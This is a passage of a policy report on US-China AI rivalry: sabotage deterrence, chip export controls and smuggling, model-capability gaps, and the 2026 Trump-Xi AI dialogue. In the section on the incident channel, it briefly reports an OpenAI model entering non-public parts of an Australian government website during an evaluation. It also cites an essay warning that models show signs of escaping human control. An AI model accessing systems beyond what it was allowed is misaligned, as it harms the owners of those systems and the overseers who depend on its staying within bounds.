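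A few officials would decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI project, relying on secret intelligence that neither country's public could examine. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. This lack of proof helps the attacker, but it might also mean that, as with the sabotage in Iran, nobody is held responsible for a mistake.

### How likely and how dangerous

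Delaney estimated the prediction's probability in three steps. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and readers disagreed with them. One put the first chance at 90 per cent, while another doubted that old party officials would take the threat so seriously. Six months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thought useful, though Delaney says the slowdown could last much longer.

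Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, compared a regime of threatened sabotage with three other futures: an international halt to dangerous AI development, an American national project that races to control AI worldwide, and light regulation much like today's. They rated each future on four dangers. "Lock-in" here means that harmful values or a harmful government become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
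|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI's researchers think the sabotage regime would slow AI while requiring little cooperation, but they call its stability "ambiguous" and expect it to last only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Compared with light regulation, they rate it as carrying less danger from AI itself but more danger of war. These ratings are the researchers' opinions, and MIRI favours a halt to AI development.

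### Models and alternatives since the first debate

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does, so both sabotage. This gives some support to the prediction that states will resort to sabotage, but doesn't suggest that the result will be calm. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

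*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision to deploy AGI before a rival does. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to strike, because waiting keeps them alive. The paper finds no such effect in an AGI race. Waiting doesn't make a global disaster less likely, since the rival may deploy anyway, so the prospect of a much worse disaster gives a state no additional reason to wait. This result depends on the assumption that the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. MAIM is meant to change that by letting the country that is behind stop the leader before it wins. This would make waiting safer if the sabotage were reliable, but otherwise states would still be tempted to deploy first.

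RAND analysts have instead proposed making countries harder to hurt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would be worth a war. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to stay roughly level in AI, and to protect and disperse their infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, also recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons.

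The leading country could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to crush its adversaries if AI gave it the power to do so. A government that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility would be hard to convince, but the promise might reassure an uncertain government enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. Delaney suggests instructing American AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

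These alternatives would probably make war less likely, but they would do little to slow research. Frelinger and Mueller say that their strategy does not aim to restrict the pace of AI. The strategy could even make later restraint harder, because a country that had dispersed and protected its data centres could break an agreement with less fear of being stopped.

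## United States controls on exports of AI chips

The United States has been withholding AI chips from China since October 2022. These export controls are the main restraint on AI development that any state now enforces abroad, since states have so far only discussed sabotaging each other's AI projects. China never agreed to the controls, but the United States can impose them without an attack because it and a few allies control the hardest steps in making advanced chips.

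### The supply chain

An AI chip's two main parts are a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it, which deliver data fast enough that the die doesn't sit idle. TSMC manufactures the logic dies for Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML makes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the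 one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nearly every advanced factory uses American equipment or design software, so TSMC needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it began to require a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on the speed of its links to other chips. This cut China off from Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100. BIS also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links, so it was legal to sell to China.

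In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using link speed as a test for its export controls. This ended sales of the H800, which had been exempt because its links to other chips were slower than the H100's. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had fast memory, so it ran trained models well. In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

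CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the limits were fixed while the performance per dollar of the best chips doubled about every two years. China would therefore fall further behind even without new rules. But more chips would exceed the limits each year, giving smugglers more to divert.

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so this was the closest the United States came to controlling exports of frontier AI itself. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May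 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100 with more than six times the processing performance of the H20.

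The H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. An exporter may send China at most half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must list anyone in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely. H200 deliveries nonetheless stalled while the Chinese government promoted domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

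### The rule on rented computing

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy, if the chips were in a data centre outside China. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November, shortly after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, links the resignation to scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

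The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators must add up the capacity of linked sites, so they can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. On that basis the new threshold is about 760 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

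Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

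It is unclear who is accountable for these decisions. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The public could comment only after the rule was in force, and the Asian governments whose data centres it affects had no vote. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

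### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the best public estimate of chip smuggling, puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the AI computing capacity in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of that capacity.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations of chips that had left legitimate supply chains. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators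 detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, most likely about a quarter. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell.

The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Both methods draw partly on the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. But the trade statistics are consistent with a large flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

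Inspectors have been easy to fool. Gregory Allen, a specialist in AI policy, told Congress that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the American government gets no help from the authorities there.

These figures exclude rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented at most that many, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many they did rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

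### Chinese-made chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents. If China could buy a tenth of Nvidia's output, it would gain more than twice as much computing power as Huawei can supply.

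High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production. Huawei has relied on foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times China's own supply of usable HBM in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 per cent.

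The controls have kept a great deal of computing power out of China, even after accounting for smuggling. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, whose share includes the chips it makes itself.

### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

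DeepSeek is the best-known case of a company that did well with limited hardware. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slow links between chips and designed the model so that only a small part of it was active at any time. But the H800 was still a powerful Nvidia chip, and DeepSeek could use it only because the first export rules left a gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

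Estimates of how far DeepSeek's next major model, V4, trailed American models depend heavily on who chose the tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) included tests that developers could not have seen and put V4 about eight months behind. V4 scored 44 per cent on one unpublished programming test, against 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As a government body, CAISI might welcome a large American lead, but it had committed to its tests before seeing the results.

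In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but American models still led in cyber skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. Earlier in 2026, however, the British institute had tested Chinese open models, which anyone can download, and found that the best were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, as Import AI (2026) reported.

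The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead over China in AI at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. Such figures can understate the lead because scores on an easy test bunch together near the top.

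By late November, forecasts for Chinese AI had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the earlier US lead at three to six months and explained that the United States was closing off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. But the November rule had been in force for less than two weeks, so these forecasts are not yet evidence that it works.

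### From less compute to slower research

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps explain how China keeps up with so few chips. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026) that distillation was not the only explanation. Chinese companies have also become very efficient, partly because they had to. To the extent that they depend on distillation, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too.

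There is also a mathematical reason why a big shortage of chips produces a short delay. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and the effective compute behind the best models, counting both chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year. If the two are otherwise alike, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

delay in years = ln k / ln g

The shares of 72 and 10 per cent give k = 7.2. If, for illustration, training runs grow fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then g = 12 and the delay is about nine and a half months. Halving China's compute again would add only a little over three months. The real relationship is messier, since a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, but the calculation shows why each further tightening gains less time than one might expect.

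Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. The gap has not widened steadily since 2022, but it might have closed if Chinese companies had been free to buy chips. Liang's complaint and the scale of the smuggling suggest that chips were a constraint. The controls therefore appear to have slowed Chinese research, probably by months rather than years.

United States export controls have not slowed the frontier, because Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it can't sell to China. The rule governing H200 sales to China requires exporters to certify that those sales will not delay American orders. When chips are scarce, export controls may therefore speed up frontier research slightly by sending more chips to the leading companies.

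### A lead to spend on safety

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls make caution possible. A company seven months ahead of its rival could spend some of that time on testing and alignment without losing its place. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep the controls, which would preserve the lead for years.

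The argument is sound but incomplete, because it depends on American companies using the lead to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mainly with each other, and the first to slow down would lose ground to the other two long before China caught up. Using the national lead this way therefore requires a domestic agreement or law, which export controls don't provide. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would use very little of a seven-month lead. Even the whole lead would be shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, though a follower with fewer chips would also take longer to catch up during a pause.

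### Self-sufficiency and trust

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and so destroy the American advantage. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips were worse.

This criticism applies more to the ban on chips than to the ban on equipment. The chip ban creates customers for Huawei, but the refusal to sell it lithography machines and HBM makes them harder to serve. As a result, Huawei has so far had more orders than it can easily fill. If Epoch AI is right, China will remain far behind in chip production until at least 2030, so the harm the critics describe is real but will mostly come after this decade.

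The damage to trust could come sooner. The rules' stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead, which makes it harder for Chinese officials to believe an American offer of equal restraint. BIS published the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, China's leader. But Salib's argument that the threat of throttling could bring China to negotiate has some force, because the United States would have little to offer in negotiations if it had nothing to withhold.

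The United States seems to have used this leverage badly with the H20 and H200. It banned the H20, allowed it again within three months, and then approved the H200, a much better chip, with no publicly known Chinese limit on AI research in return. China turned down much of what it was offered. It might value the very best chips more, but each year of progress at Huawei makes any American chip less valuable in a negotiation.

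### The same supply chain under a joint limit

If governments agreed how much new computing capacity each country could add, a few companies (TSMC, ASML and the HBM makers) could in principle enforce those limits by refusing orders that exceeded them. The American rules already include some of the administrative measures this would need, including a cap on volume, independent tests of shipments, lists of remote users and a threshold that counts linked data centres together. Officials wrote the rules to keep China behind, but a limit on both countries would require much the same paperwork.

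China has no reason to stop smugglers who bring it chips that the United States wants to withhold. A joint limit would have a large advantage over the present controls, because if China valued the agreement, it would have a reason to prosecute smugglers, as it prosecuted He Jiankui for editing embryos, and to report what it found.

Supply-chain controls can only restrict new chips. The United States already has most of the existing ones, so a freeze on deliveries would preserve its lead, and China would see it much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. A limit that applied equally to both countries would have to cover the chips already in American data centres, and American companies would resist that far more than a ban on sales to China. An agreement would also have to start from a count of chips that both sides believed, and the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. The two ends of Epoch AI's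 range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the number of chips in DeepSeek's V3 cluster.

China's own factories would matter more every year to any limit on its production of AI chips. In 2026 they still depend on foreign memory, so foreign suppliers could enforce most of a limit. Once China can make good chips without foreign parts, enforcement will require inspectors in its factories and its government's consent. The United States would therefore gain more by trading its control of the supply chain while that control lasts, but its success in keeping China behind gives American officials little reason to hurry.

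## The United States and China: AI as a national interest and the talks of 2026

The United States keeps its best chips from China because it regards advanced AI as a source of national power, and China is building its own chip industry for much the same reason. In 2026 the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI, and their leaders met three times between May and November. How far these talks can go depends on what each government thinks it would lose by slowing down.

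### Why a state might want to be first

Militaries can use advanced AI to find flaws in an enemy's software, search satellite images, steer drones and help design weapons. AI may also raise economic growth by doing work that people do now, and a richer country can afford a stronger army.

A country can get both of these benefits without being first. A factory, a hospital and most parts of an army can gain a great deal from a model that is six months behind the best one. Fear of a decisive lead is a separate reason to want to be first. If AI systems improve their successors, the leader's advantage might grow until the rival could neither catch up nor defend itself. Anyone who believes this will see second place as dangerous in itself.

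Officials often mix these arguments, which makes restraint look like a bigger sacrifice than it may be. A limit on frontier research would still let a state use the models it already has. A government that expects to win a decisive lead would give up the most, but it also has the most to fear from a rival's project or from losing control of its own.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). She thought this made aggressive joint action very difficult.

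### The proposal for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a race to AGI its top recommendation of the year. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's orders the highest priority rating, so that suppliers had to fill them before others. Private companies would still do the research, whereas the army had run the original project.

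The commission gave little evidence that China had a comparable project. The history of the Manhattan Project should have made it more careful. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, investigators following the Allied armies had found that the German effort was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had given up. Almost everyone else carried on, because the project had its own momentum and people now saw other uses for the bomb.

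Congress did not create the programme, but the Trump administration adopted the programme's aim. An executive order of January 2025 made it policy to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance". The administration used its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, to cut regulation and speed up building data centres. That November Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission uses AI and data from government laboratories to speed up science, so it is a smaller undertaking than a state project to reach AGI.

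In September 2026 Trump told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He was playing down the need to slow development, according to ABC News.

### Chinese plans and the Qiushi essay

In 2017, China's government published a plan that described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025, is mostly about using AI. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

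China could meet most of the AI Plus targets with models that already exist, so a limit on frontier research would interfere less with this policy than with the American aim of dominance. But China also wants to match American technology, and its army expects AI to change warfare, so the two countries' aims differ only in emphasis.

Chinese leaders have been more willing than Trump to talk about losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

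The essay is good evidence that party officials may now take this danger seriously in public, but weaker evidence about policy, since a journal essay does not commit the government to limit any Chinese laboratory. Talk of human control also has diplomatic uses. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that it lets China present itself as the responsible side, and that looser chip controls were among the things Xi most wanted from Trump.

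Each government has also suspected that calls for a slowdown served the other's interests. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Which country a slowdown would help depends on its terms. Limiting both countries to the same pace would preserve the leader's advantage, while a pause at a fixed level of capability would let the other catch up.

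### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

Soon after the commission reported, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to the case for racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argued that this belief makes a race look disastrous as well as necessary. China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might go to war to stop it. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. A government that did keep control would hold so much power that American democracy might not survive.

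One objection to restraint is that China may race anyway, and that an American loss would be worse than a dangerous American victory. Katzke and Futerman answer that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma," in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Whether they are right depends on how likely the two governments think a catastrophe is.

### A race with a chance of catastrophe

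A small game with invented numbers shows why. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each state. A state that races alone gets 4 if it succeeds and −6 if the race ends in catastrophe. If p is the chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth on average

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

This is less than 3 whenever p is above 10 per cent. Above that threshold, a state that was sure its rival would hold back would rather hold back too than race alone.

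To include the rival's choice, suppose also that each state gets 2 if both race and nothing goes wrong, and that a state gets 0 if it holds back while its rival wins. Both states lose 6 in a catastrophe, whichever state caused it, and a catastrophe is equally likely whether one state races or both do. The table shows a state's average result if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 20 per cent.

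| What happens | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both states race | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The state holds back and its rival races | −0.3 | −1.2 |

At 5 per cent the state faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. At 20 per cent this becomes an assurance game, in which the state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does but still races if it expects its rival to race.

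Suppose that American officials accept the 5 per cent estimate and Chinese officials the 20 per cent one. China would keep an agreement that it could verify. The United States would be tempted to break it, because knowing that China had stopped would make racing worth 3.5 instead of 3. If China foresaw this, it would race too and get 0.4 by its own estimate. Better inspection of China would not solve this problem.

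A penalty could solve this problem. If inspectors had an even chance of catching an American violation, the penalty would have to exceed 1 to outweigh the gain of 0.5. New evidence, such as an accident that raised the American estimate above 10 per cent, could also solve it.

Two governments that both accept the 20 per cent figure can still end up racing. On these numbers, each will hold back only if it is at least 62 per cent sure that the other will too. A state that thinks the danger is high therefore needs to know what its rival believes as well as what its rival is doing.

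The model probably understates one danger of racing, because two states in a hurry are likely to take more risks than one. If a second state joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to more than 40 per cent, each state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Nobody knows the real value of p. Trump compared the fear of AI killing everyone to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, which suggests he would put p near zero. A leading safety researcher at Anthropic warned in September of a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, according to ABC News. The tipping point in this game is also 10 per cent, but only because of the payoffs chosen here.

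Amodei's claim that a country gives up little by going slightly slower can be put in the same terms. The figure of 3 was for restraint that sacrificed a fair amount and removed the danger entirely. Suppose a mild joint slowdown is worth 3.8 if all goes well, because it sacrifices less, but leaves some chance of catastrophe. A state that puts the danger of racing at 5 per cent will prefer the slowdown only if slowing down cuts that danger to about 3 per cent. So Amodei has to be right both that a mild slowdown sacrifices little and that it makes a real difference to safety. He has warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", so he does see some disadvantage in slowing down.

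### The talks before the September summit

Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the quarrels that had strained relations in the preceding weeks, including a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American AI on an industrial scale.

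On Sunday 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. He proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. China did not immediately accept the proposal, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's state news agency described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026).

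China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but Biden administration officials had already discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

Expectations for the summit were modest. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on AI's worst dangers. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the US Department of Justice. Hours later Xi, standing next to him at the White House, said that AI must always remain under human control.

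### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published the results late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. The two texts are close in substance but use different names.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
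| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American wording does not mean that the two countries agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense of systems far beyond the best humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that China "respects" the American change, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the old term. The disagreement is harmless in a press release, but a treaty would need both governments to define the systems it covered in the same way.

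Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would then tell the other. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The September texts do not make clear whether the United States would have to warn China about such an event.

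The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS News that the summit produced no major breakthrough but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Trump's refusal to brake

On 26 September, the day after the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI. He also rejected combining the two countries' efforts, "because we're leading by a lot", according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

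Zaidi and Dafoe found the same attitude among American officials in 1946, who expected their lead to last and saw no need to trade it away. This attitude also fits poorly with the usual case for racing, because a country with a large lead can slow down a little and still stay first. Trump's position makes sense if he sees almost no danger in AI, because then even a slowdown that kept the United States ahead would achieve nothing.

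Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* went further on what the November talks should cover. It comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

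The account proposed that the two sides first agree on how to grade AI risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must include, and what happens if it fails to report. The account also proposed giving other countries a say. The United States could accept the first two proposals without changing its position, but the third is close to the global governance that Kratsios had ruled out.

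### Bessent's agenda for November

Bessent gave the American account of the agenda in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They were also setting up the direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

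China's public summary did not mention testing before release or human authority over decisions, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. That omission doesn't show that China objected to either. An American official expected the talks to follow the detailed agenda, but China had publicly agreed only to discuss risks and benefits.

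By 17 November neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a call from Washington would not help unless Chinese officials believed it. They would have reason to doubt it, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident.

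The gap might be filled as a similar one was during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed which incidents each had to report to the other immediately, namely accidental or unexplained ones that might detonate a nuclear weapon and so risk a nuclear war. A similar agreement for AI would be harder to write, because loss of control over a model is not as easy to recognise as a nuclear detonation.

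Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that. Methods for testing models are a reasonable place to start, but sharing them carries some risk, because a test that shows whether a model can attack a power grid also helps its developers measure their progress towards that capability.

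### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its chip restrictions again. Trump told NBC that they had talked about SI and shared a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, but added that they "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control and suppress SI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

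The phrase "minimum guardrails" therefore had no agreed meaning. It might have covered only the incident channel, or also tests that neither country had yet described. Without an agreed definition, neither government could break the commitment or check whether the other had kept it.

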